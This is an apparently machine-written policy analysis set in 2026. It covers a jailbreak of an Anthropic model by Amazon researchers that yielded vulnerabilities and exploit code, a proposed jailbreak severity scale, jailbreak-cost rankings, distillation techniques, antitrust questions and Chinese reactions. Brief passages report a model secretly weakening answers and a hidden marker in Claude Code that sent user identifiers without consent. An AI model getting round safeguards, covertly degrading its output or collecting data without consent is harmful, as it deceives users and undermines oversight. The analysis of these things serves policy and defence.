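### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's partners in drafting the jailbreak framework, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, came from Project Glasswing. The project began in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an article by Anthropic staff, describes Mythos Preview as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits (attacks on software flaws) from start to finish on its own. Anthropic expected other models to catch up, so it gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders first. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

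Amazon, Microsoft and Google had useful experience for judging jailbreaks. But they also sell Claude through their cloud platforms, so they lose business when the government withdraws a model.

### What Amazon found

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The Wall Street Journal reported that the researchers had alerted US officials, according to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*.

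Anthropic then ran the same tests on other models, and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. It also tried the exploit on eight models, including the small Haiku 4.5, and every one produced the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that Amazon's method had unlocked only routine defensive work.

Anthropic deliberately sets Fable 5's classifier to block some routine requests that are probably harmless, because the classifier can't perfectly distinguish a defender looking for flaws from an attacker. Anthropic calls this the safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic says Amazon's method got Fable 5 to answer requests within this margin but did not reach the dangerous abilities beyond it.

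Anthropic's tests show that the flaws Amazon found were easy to find, but they don't show what Fable 5 would have found if someone had used the same method on harder code. That matters because Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote that the method exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but it did not describe any test on vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 can find.

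The government lifted the order after Anthropic fixed the problem, which does not show that it considered the problem minor. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the method in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic says, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts thought well of the old safeguards, even though their failure had led to the order.

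Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He did not say there whether the original finding had been serious. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the department under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but wrote on LinkedIn that the Trump administration's record showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reported.

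### The severity scale

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of its framework for cybersecurity jailbreaks. The draft sorts them into five Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on the sum of four scores. The last column of this table applies the criteria to Amazon's finding, based on what Anthropic disclosed.

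| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can do things that existing tools and weaker models don't allow | None, if Anthropic's tests settle the matter |
| Breadth | The same method works on many targets or kinds of attack | Some: it revealed several vulnerabilities, with exploit code for one |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the method into an attack takes few attempts and little skill with AI models | Unclear: the prompting seems to have been simple, but finding a flaw is only part of an attack |
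| Discoverability | The method is public or easy to guess | Low while only Amazon knew it, higher if simply asking Fable 5 to fix code was enough |

A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring, however simple or well known it is. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding is CJS-0. But if the method would also have worked on harder code, the gain was not zero and the other three scores count. The June dispute was largely about capability gain, and Anthropic, which had been on one side of the dispute, wrote the draft just afterward.

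The criterion itself is reasonable. Anthropic illustrates it with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Someone who had jailbroken a model that month to find the flaw, when no other tool could, would have gained a lot, but would gain nothing today because every scanner detects it.

A jailbreak's score depends on how well other companies protect their models. By September 2026, the Chinese lab Zhipu had a model, GLM-5.3, that was also good at building exploits on its own. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time (Fasano et al.). If a jailbreak lets Fable 5 do only what GLM-5.3 readily does, it now scores zero, even if it would have scored highly in June. That score is right in the narrow sense that an attacker could just use GLM-5.3, but American companies can't keep dangerous abilities rare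 by agreeing among themselves.

Under the draft, a company may raise the level that the four scores produce but may not lower it. This would stop a company from playing down a finding after scoring it, but not from choosing low scores in the first place. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the leading developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, he says that in his experience the labs listen but dispute severity, set their own deadlines for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. Shared criteria would at least give researchers a standard to appeal to.

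Anthropic promised to start work immediately on mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks. It also announced a round-the-clock team to monitor the main channels for reporting jailbreaks, and opened a new channel for Fable 5 on the security platform HackerOne.

### Commitments to the government

Fortune (2026) interpreted Anthropic's offer to the government as an attempt to deal with security concerns early and avoid further release delays. Anthropic promised officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with its own staff working alongside the government's testers. It promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and share its threat reports before publishing them. It also offered computing power and dedicated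 teams for joint research.

Anthropic acknowledged that the commitments partly reflected existing work, including nearly two years of pre-release testing with the government. The June order came despite that testing, so earlier access alone may not prevent another one. A common severity scale would help more if officials agreed to use it when deciding whether to intervene.

Anthropic had asked for a "durable, transparent process", but there is little public sign of one. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced its own framework for evaluating frontier AI in August but chose not to release it. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell how officials would judge another finding like Amazon's.

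The companies have been more open about their side. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 10 November 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a rating system for jailbreaks in the style of CVSS, the usual scale for software vulnerabilities. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of use, which closely match criteria in Anthropic's draft. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all belong to the Forum, so the proposal is probably the next version of the July framework. The companies had not agreed to follow it as a standard.

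### The September accord

The closest thing to the voluntary standard Anthropic suggested is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. (The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence".) In December, Reuters reported that the administration had set deadlines for outside auditing.

Audits under the accord examine how a company supervises itself, while the jailbreak framework is for grading individual flaws. An auditor could use the framework to check whether a company fixes its worst jailbreaks quickly, but only if the company or the government asks for that.

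Independent tests suggest that a common minimum standard for safeguards would matter more than further improvements at Anthropic. In July, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceX's Grok 4.5 each failed for less than $300, and Grok failed for $24 in its weakest area. FAR.AI also published a minimal standard consisting only of defences that other developers had already adopted, which suggests that the weaker companies could catch up without inventing new ones.

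### How the labs share information about distillation

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications* list. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes an agreement that all the members signed in March 2025 to exchange information about flaws in models, threats to them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may share technical clues and details of suspected culprits. Threats include attempts to gain unauthorised access, so distillation through fake accounts fits this category.

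Such clues are useful because distillers spread their requests around. Suppose Anthropic closes 300 accounts that connected through the same few servers and gives OpenAI the servers' addresses. OpenAI can then check whether any of its own customers connect through them. Neither company has to reveal what its customers wrote.

In February 2026, the Forum reported in its *Progress Update* that members had exchanged information including security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. It had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data on cyber and biological risks. The Forum did not mention distillation, name any campaign or say how many accounts its members had closed as a result. A week later, Anthropic made its first accusations against Chinese labs, partly with corroboration from industry partners, and said it was sharing technical indicators with other labs, cloud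 providers and the authorities.

The Forum published an issue brief on adversarial distillation the same day. It describes methods for developers to look out for, some of which involve more than collecting answers. For example, a distiller may ask Claude to criticise and improve another model's reasoning. Or the distiller may train a third model to tell the teacher's replies from the student's, and reward the student whenever that model classifies its reply as the teacher's. The Forum warns that people also use all these methods for harmless purposes, which is one reason evidence from several companies is more useful than one company's suspicions.

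In April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to detect Chinese distillation. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, says the companies announced this on 6 April and calls it a strong first step. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* attributes the news to Bloomberg. The Forum's list of publications contains no announcement from that month, so the news may have come from Bloomberg's reporting rather than a formal statement.

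It is hard to say what this cooperation has achieved. The channel for sharing information about threats is private, although the Forum's director told Congress in June that trusted channels were needed to get information about frontier AI to the public (Meserole, 2026). The most detailed public account that draws on several companies' models is the September advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI.

The advisory combines several companies' records, but its list of copied models contains at least one error. According to the list, DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, both after this period and long after R1 came out. DeepSeek may well have copied them later for other models.

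The agencies also recommended that the labs compare activity across model developers, cloud platforms and routing services, and subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers. Anthropic had dropped a similar practice in June after researchers protested. It had been secretly weakening answers, though for frontier model development rather than distillation.

### Antitrust

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so the labs' legal risk depends on what they agree to do. If Anthropic gives OpenAI a list of suspicious servers, OpenAI can still decide which accounts to close. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in a joint policy statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The labs would take a bigger risk if they agreed to refuse the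 same customers or to hold back new models until a certain date.

The Forum limited its 2025 agreement to risks to national security and public safety, and says its legal arrangements ensure compliance with antitrust law. Distillation falls only partly within those limits because it is also a commercial problem. The Decoder reports that US authorities estimate it costs American labs billions of dollars a year in lost revenue. In its brief, the Forum concentrates on safety, arguing that copied models may lack the original's safeguards. That is a real concern, but a court would also look at how the cooperation affects competition.

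Talks about the pace of AI development are more delicate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said companies didn't need to wait for a waiver to work on safety. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press covered the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

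The suit will be hard to win if it rests mainly on public remarks. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege more than parallel behaviour by competitors. The suit also concerns slowing down, not exchanging data about distillers. But the suit gives the labs' lawyers reason to worry about any joint meeting on when to release models.

Some antitrust experts would prefer guidance from regulators to a formal exemption. Guidance is probably enough for sharing information about distillers, since the 2014 statement already covers something similar. An exemption could be difficult to keep narrow, because rivals allowed to discuss when a model is safe to release could easily end up discussing when to compete.

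But guidance wouldn't stop private lawsuits like the one in September, so the labs would need firmer protection for a joint pause. They wouldn't need it if the government imposed the pause or a company slowed down alone, because neither depends on an agreement between competitors. On 30 November, Anthropic postponed its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards against hacking, and called for federal pauses in AI training, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

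### Cooperation at home and agreement with China

A pause in the United States would not bind Chinese labs. Amodei also favours an agreement between the United States and China, and it is debatable whether Anthropic's other policies make one more or less likely.

Cooperation at home and the exclusion of China support each other. Distillers switch between American companies' models, so Anthropic's bans are more effective if OpenAI and Google recognise the same operators. The government has more reason to trust a lab with sensitive information if the lab keeps Chinese state-linked users out. A lab can also delay a model more easily if its foreign rivals can't use the time to copy the previous one.

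The argument against this policy is that it makes China less willing to negotiate. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that in September China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its AI models. An analyst quoted by ASIS International said that Washington increasingly treats technological competition "less as a matter of innovation, and more as one of national security", whether or not the beliefs behind this are fully substantiated. Chinese officials could easily see a proposed limit on AI as another way to keep China behind, especially if it comes from a company that has publicly called for extending the American lead.

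Countries can negotiate while taking hostile measures against each other. During the Cold War, the United States signed arms control treaties with the Soviet Union while restricting exports of advanced technology to it. The White House memorandum on distillation appeared in April, when Trump was preparing for a trip to Beijing. Axios expected him to use the trip to seek economic concessions and reset parts of the relationship, and he still went in May. However, a visit is much easier to arrange than a treaty, and an AI agreement would probably require each side to let the other check what its labs are doing.

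Sharing intelligence about attackers strains relations with China less than claiming that copying is the core of the country's AI development and using that claim to argue for tighter chip controls. Toner (2026), testifying to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April, favoured measures against distillation that also help with other threats, such as intelligence sharing. Toner warned that some alternatives could make American companies less competitive, and that it would be a mistake to assume Chinese advances rest solely on theft. The labs can exchange server addresses without assuming this, and doing so gives Beijing little to object to.

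The severity framework could help with an agreement. Anthropic hoped its June proposals might offer "the beginnings of a template for effective global coordination", and a Chinese lab could apply the published criteria to its own models without access to Claude. GLM-5.3 would be an obvious place to start, since its weak safeguards are a problem for defenders in both countries.

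## Effects on Chinese developers and AI companies

By July 2026, programmers in China who used Claude at work faced pressure from Anthropic, which was closing accounts, and from some employers, which were telling staff to stop using it. The employers' rules are better documented than the effects of the closures, but several of those rules had little to do with Anthropic's actions that month.

### What large companies told their staff

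Alibaba acted within days after the hidden marker in Claude Code was exposed. In an internal notice on 2 July, it listed the program as high-risk software and barred staff from using it in the office from 10 July, according to *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen, 2026). Alibaba owns Shen's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, but other outlets confirmed the ban. *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (AsiaOne, 2026) cites a person familiar with the order. *Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns* (Caixin, 2026) cites an insider who said employees also had to uninstall Anthropic's models and switch to Qoder, Alibaba's own AI assistant.

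The ban may not have ended all use of Claude at Alibaba. Anthropic's count of exchanges by Alibaba runs to 31 July, three weeks after the ban took effect, though there are no daily figures to show how many came in those weeks. Some employees may also have had access to Claude through an internal cloud platform. A reader commenting on ChinAI's *Claude Code's Future in China?* (2026), an issue of Jeffrey Ding's newsletter on Chinese AI, said that people they knew at Alibaba had described such a platform about a year earlier. These people still preferred Claude Code on their own computers because it was more convenient, and they thought its model was better than what they got in Qoder.

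Hsiao's *Alibaba reportedly bans Claude Code for employees, citing security concerns* (2026) connects the ban with a wider shift in China towards domestic coding tools. That shift began before the marker became public. According to 北京青年报's *工信部要求排查AI编程工具Claude Code* (2026), Tencent removed Claude Code from its internal menu in November 2025 and later restored it, but most staff gradually moved to the company's own Codebuddy. The delivery company Meituan and the retailer JD.com had reportedly told programmers to cut back on Claude and apply for permission if they needed it. All three companies declined to comment.

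After Anthropic restricted Chinese-owned companies, ByteDance stopped using Claude on its own infrastructure and said it would rely on domestic models, according to Digital Watch's *ByteDance cuts use of Claude after Anthropic blocks China access*. By 2026 it was reportedly reimbursing engineers for personal subscriptions. In November it barred outside AI tools, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, from its most sensitive code repositories and documents, with exceptions for some work by its AI research team, Seed. 东方财富网's *字节跳动据悉限制使用Claude、Codex等外部AI工具* (2026) reported that the rule applies even to accounts employees pay for themselves.

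An insider quoted in 每经网's *字节跳动限制外部AI工具访问内部资料？* (2026) said staff could still use personal accounts in their private lives and for work with public information. This helps engineers little, because a coding assistant is most useful when it can read the company's code.

Hong Dingkun, a technology vice-president at ByteDance, told staff that leaks of sensitive material would have very serious consequences. He also said that banning the alternatives was a poor way to promote a company's own product. ByteDance's rule also covers OpenAI's Codex, which the marker in Claude Code would not explain, and this suggests that his concern about leaks was sincere. Anthropic had revealed in September that it had received internal code and working passwords from several major Chinese companies, but the reports on ByteDance's rule don't mention this.

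Some American companies also cut off their staff's access to Claude. Goldman Sachs stopped its bankers in Hong Kong from using Anthropic's models in April, and JPMorgan Chase did the same in June (Lo, 2026, *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*). Both banks acted on a strict reading of Anthropic's terms. These are among the clearest cases of lost access, and both came before the July crackdown.

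### The government's warning

On 8 July, the National Vulnerability Database, a platform run by China's industry ministry, warned of a serious "backdoor" risk in Claude Code. It advised users to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to one without the code, according to The Standard's *China issues backdoor security alert over Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026). It also urged organisations to restrict development tools' external connections and monitor traffic on their core networks.

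This was a security warning rather than a ban. ChinAI points out that by advising developers to upgrade, the Chinese government platform acknowledged that they might not want to give the program up. The platform was also recommending a newer version of a product that Anthropic doesn't allow anyone in China to use. Anthropic replied that it did not permit access from China, Quartz (2026) reported.

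The database described the marker as a way to send users' location and identity-related identifiers to remote servers without consent. This is broadly right about consent but overstates the marker's precision, since a time zone setting doesn't show where the user is.

### Individual developers

In January 2026, the writer Afra Wang met a few dozen AI developers in Shanghai and around Hangzhou, and none of them used a Chinese coding tool. They used Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Google's Antigravity, and mentioned Claude more often than any other model. Wang acknowledged that there might be some confirmation bias, and people who talk to a visiting technology writer are not a random sample.

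After Alibaba's ban, a popular post on the question-and-answer site Zhihu predicted that every mainstream Chinese technology company would ban Claude Code by the following Monday. The author, who seemed to know the industry well, wrote that companies had until then unofficially let employees "secretly use it", and that their programmers rarely used the companies' own coding tools. ChinAI, which translates the post, notes that the predicted bans did not come.

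Market figures may overstate how widely Chinese programmers use domestic tools. The research firm IDC gave Qoder 47.6% of the Chinese market for AI coding tools. Ding could not find IDC's full method but suspects that the figure comes from surveys of companies. If so, a company that has bought Qoder for 1,000 programmers would count as a Qoder customer even if half of them used Claude Code instead.

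There are no comparable figures for individuals who lost access after July. In October, 袁 wrote that many people in mainland China had used Claude for years and still had their accounts. Some users believed Anthropic was less likely to ban people who only chatted with Claude than those who gave it complicated technical work. If they are right, the bans affect programmers most, who have the most reason to want Claude and may find Chinese models a poorer substitute.

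It is also unclear whether resold access became more expensive. The Washington Post found heavily discounted subscriptions, but these can't show whether prices rose over time. Antipov reported that by late November sellers were looking for real people to stand in as account holders. Paying these people adds to a seller's costs, so prices may well have risen, but the search for them shows that the trade was still going.

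Developers who lose Claude don't always move to a Chinese model. The startup founder in Beijing who lost Claude Code in April replaced it with Codex. Others chose a Chinese model. If Anthropic's September report is right, they sometimes still got Claude's answers, because Moonshot and DeepSeek were passing customers' requests to Claude.

### Offers to displaced users

Within hours of Anthropic announcing its ownership rule in September 2025, the Chinese provider Zhipu (Z.ai) released a migration kit for Claude users, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*. Zhipu promised an easy switch to its GLM-4.5 model, compatibility with existing Claude workflows and three times the throughput of Claude's basic tier. A developer package cost a fraction of Claude's price and included 20 million free tokens.

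Coding agents use tokens quickly. At the 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange that Nathan Lambert assumed for the distillation campaigns, the 20 million free tokens would last for 800 to 2,000 exchanges, which a busy programmer could use in a few weeks. The free tokens were therefore more of a trial than a lasting subsidy. Compatibility probably mattered more, because a team could keep its tools and change only the model behind them.

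Alibaba had made a similar offer in 2024, after OpenAI restricted API access for developers in China. It offered free tokens and low prices to those who moved to its Qwen-plus model.

In 2026, Chinese companies also promoted their tools through new releases and employers. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of Fable 5's suspension, Alibaba steered its own staff to Qoder, and Tencent gave employees free tokens for a choice of models. An employer can switch thousands of programmers to a new tool at once, though they may not like it. The Zhihu author expected the tools to improve anyway, because any tool gets better with enough users and steady feedback.

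### How China answered the accusations

Chinese officials responded mainly to the US government rather than to Anthropic. On 24 April, the day after the White House memorandum on distillation, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the allegations groundless and "deliberate attacks on China's development and progress in the AI industry", as Chen and Zhang quote him. He urged Washington to cooperate instead.

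The Commerce Ministry gave a fuller answer on 27 July, after US officials accused Moonshot of copying Fable and threatened sanctions. In CSET's translation, the ministry argued that the Americans were ignoring how little time separates the release of Chinese and American models. It mentioned nearly 200 American startups that had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models. It threatened to take "all measures necessary" to defend Chinese interests, but also proposed more dialogue on AI.

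The argument about timing has some force for Moonshot's Kimi K3, because Fable 5 had been available only briefly. Moonshot credited original changes to the model's architecture, CTech reports. The timing argument is weaker as a general defence, because labs could collect replies from older models for months.

Tian Feng, the former SenseTime institute dean quoted in the Global Times, called distillation a common way to compress models and said Chinese companies had advanced through lawful data and better algorithms. He argued that the accusations were meant to hold back Chinese AI and draw attention away from Anthropic's own use of pirated books. He also called for international rules that distinguish legitimate innovation from "malicious infringement". Under such rules, the use of fake accounts could still count as infringement even though distillation is common.

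The Fudan University article, published in May, makes a more detailed case. It cites Alpaca and Vicuna, two early models from Stanford and Berkeley that learned from the output of OpenAI's models, as evidence that Western researchers did the same thing without being called thieves. It also argues that distillation can't transfer advances in architecture and efficiency, and lists several of DeepSeek's, including a method that reduces the memory a model needs for long texts. These are good examples of original Chinese work, but they don't show where the same labs' models learned to write code or use tools, the abilities Anthropic says the labs took.

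According to the Fudan article, American restrictions will hurt Chinese labs at first, by making the late stages of training more expensive and leaving labs short of good synthetic data, but will push developers towards more fundamental innovation over a longer period. This combines the two main predictions about the crackdown, that it will slow Chinese labs and that it will strengthen them.

### Signs that the labs are slowing down

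Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Shen in June that Fable 5's built-in limits would be much harder to get around than the regional ban. Five months later, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) provided the best evidence of a resulting slowdown. Two people familiar with the matter said Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so. One partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation.

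This claim comes from one anonymous person with knowledge of Z.ai's plans, and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment. If that person is right, Z.ai relied on distillation enough that losing it delayed a flagship model, which fits Anthropic's account better than the Commerce Ministry's.

The delay was also short. The article appeared on 26 November, before the planned month was over, and Z.ai had still hoped to release the model by the end of the year. On that schedule, the safeguards and its other problems together would have delayed the release by about a month. The same person expected the new chip rule to push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

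GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released on 23 November. A lab can easily miss a deadline with a model that much larger, even if nobody interferes with its data.

Moonshot's expected delay is longer but has less to do with Anthropic, because it depends on access to chips. The company usually leaves six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that it expects this to become a year or more if it loses all its computing power overseas, which had not happened by late November. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) also lists DeepSeek among the labs with stalled models.

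### How far behind the Chinese models are

If the restrictions are working, the gap between Chinese and American models should eventually widen. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that proprietary models had already reached. On 3 December, the leading Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, while Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind.

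Other measures give a larger gap. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete in half of their attempts. By its figures, when a closed model can complete tasks that take a person 12 hours, the best open model can complete tasks that take about 7 hours.

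*How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed the frontier by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Labs may tune their models to public tests or train on the questions by accident. Either would make open models look closer to the frontier than they are in ordinary use.

These figures can't show a trend because each was calculated differently. Raschka's 93 days describes a single model, while Epoch AI's four months is an average over most of a year, so the lower number isn't evidence of an improvement. The figures also compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is only roughly the same as comparing China with the United States.

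The latest figure is also too early to show whether Anthropic's newest defences work. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, less than two weeks after Anthropic described its two-stage classifier and almost a month before the chip rule took effect. Most of the model's training must have happened earlier. American companies can also change the gap. Anthropic decided on 30 November to postpone its latest model by six weeks, which keeps the public frontier in place for longer and gives Chinese labs time to catch up without working any faster.

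### Whether exclusion helps Chinese models

Lo predicted in June that Chinese AI might benefit most. He argued that if foreigners could not use the best American models, most would switch to "good enough" Chinese ones at a fraction of the cost. Investors seemed to agree, since Z.ai's shares jumped when it released GLM-5.2 that month.

Lo was writing about the US export order, which shut out Canadians and Germans along with everyone else. The order lasted 18 days, and Anthropic's own ban doesn't apply to most of those people. A company in Munich that tried a Chinese model in June could return to Fable 5 in July. It might have kept a Chinese model as a backup in case the US government intervened again, but that would be an effect of the order, not of Anthropic's crackdown on users in China.

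Chinese models were already popular abroad, including among customers who had never lost access to Claude. Fudan University cites early April figures in which DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most popular model on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models. The American startups that lobbied for access to Chinese models could also buy Claude. The Standard's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* reports that many companies prefer Chinese models to more powerful but more expensive American ones.

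Price alone can explain much of this. In September, Mozilla found that an open model scored two points below Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at 30% of the price. The gap is small partly because Anthropic's safeguards made Fable 5 fall back to a weaker model during the index's tests. Customers can also run an open model on their own servers and adapt it. An analyst quoted by DW said that openness lets Chinese labs draw on developers around the world to test and improve their models.

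The prediction is more convincing for the market inside China. A ban on Claude protects domestic coding tools from their strongest competitor, much as a tariff would, and gives them users whose feedback can help improve them. But Anthropic never offered Claude in China, so the protection is not new, and it works only to the extent that programmers there stop using Claude. The crackdown may have made the protection more effective, but there is too little evidence on actual use to show by how much.

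If distillation has kept Chinese labs' costs down, the two predicted effects also counteract each other. The Business Times says the new restrictions threaten a key advantage of these labs, their ability to develop competitive models much more cheaply. A lab that has to spend more on data and computing may need to raise its prices, and would then lose some of the customers it was expected to gain from the exclusion.

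### Several causes at once

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* attributes the labs' troubles to both the US government and their American rivals. The effects of the two are hard to separate, because Anthropic reported its stronger defences in October, the chip rule followed in November, and both affect the same labs. OpenAI was also acting against distillation, so Anthropic would not be solely responsible even for a delay caused entirely by lost data.

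The effects of losing distilled data and losing access to chips also multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab can rent 20 units of computing a month and needs 100 units to train a model with distilled data or 200 without it. Training with the data takes five months. It takes ten if the lab loses the data or if a chip rule halves the computing it can rent, and twenty if both happen. Each measure alone adds five months, but together they add fifteen, and there is no correct way to divide the remaining five months between Anthropic and the Commerce Department.

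The labs' own research can also hide a slowdown. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion. If that is true, the design has made up for some of the time Z.ai lost, and comparing release dates or scores would understate how much the restrictions slowed the company.

Comparing the accused labs with ByteDance could help separate the effect of losing Claude's outputs from that of the chip rule, which applies to all of them. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the Seed team that the company would not use distillation to improve its models even if that meant falling behind for a while, according to 快科技's *字节跳动被指限制员工使用外部AI 知情人士回应* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor the US intelligence agencies named ByteDance among the distillers in September. If the accused labs fall behind ByteDance over the next year, the loss of Claude's outputs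 is a more likely reason than the chip rule. The comparison would be rough, because ByteDance is much richer than Z.ai or Moonshot and can more easily afford other chips.

Moonshot's next major model may give earlier evidence of how much the company depended on Claude. Moonshot released K3 in mid-July, so at its usual pace the next model is due around January 2027. If it arrives on time and performs close to the best American models, that would be evidence against heavy dependence. A delay would be harder to interpret, because a loss of chips could also explain it.
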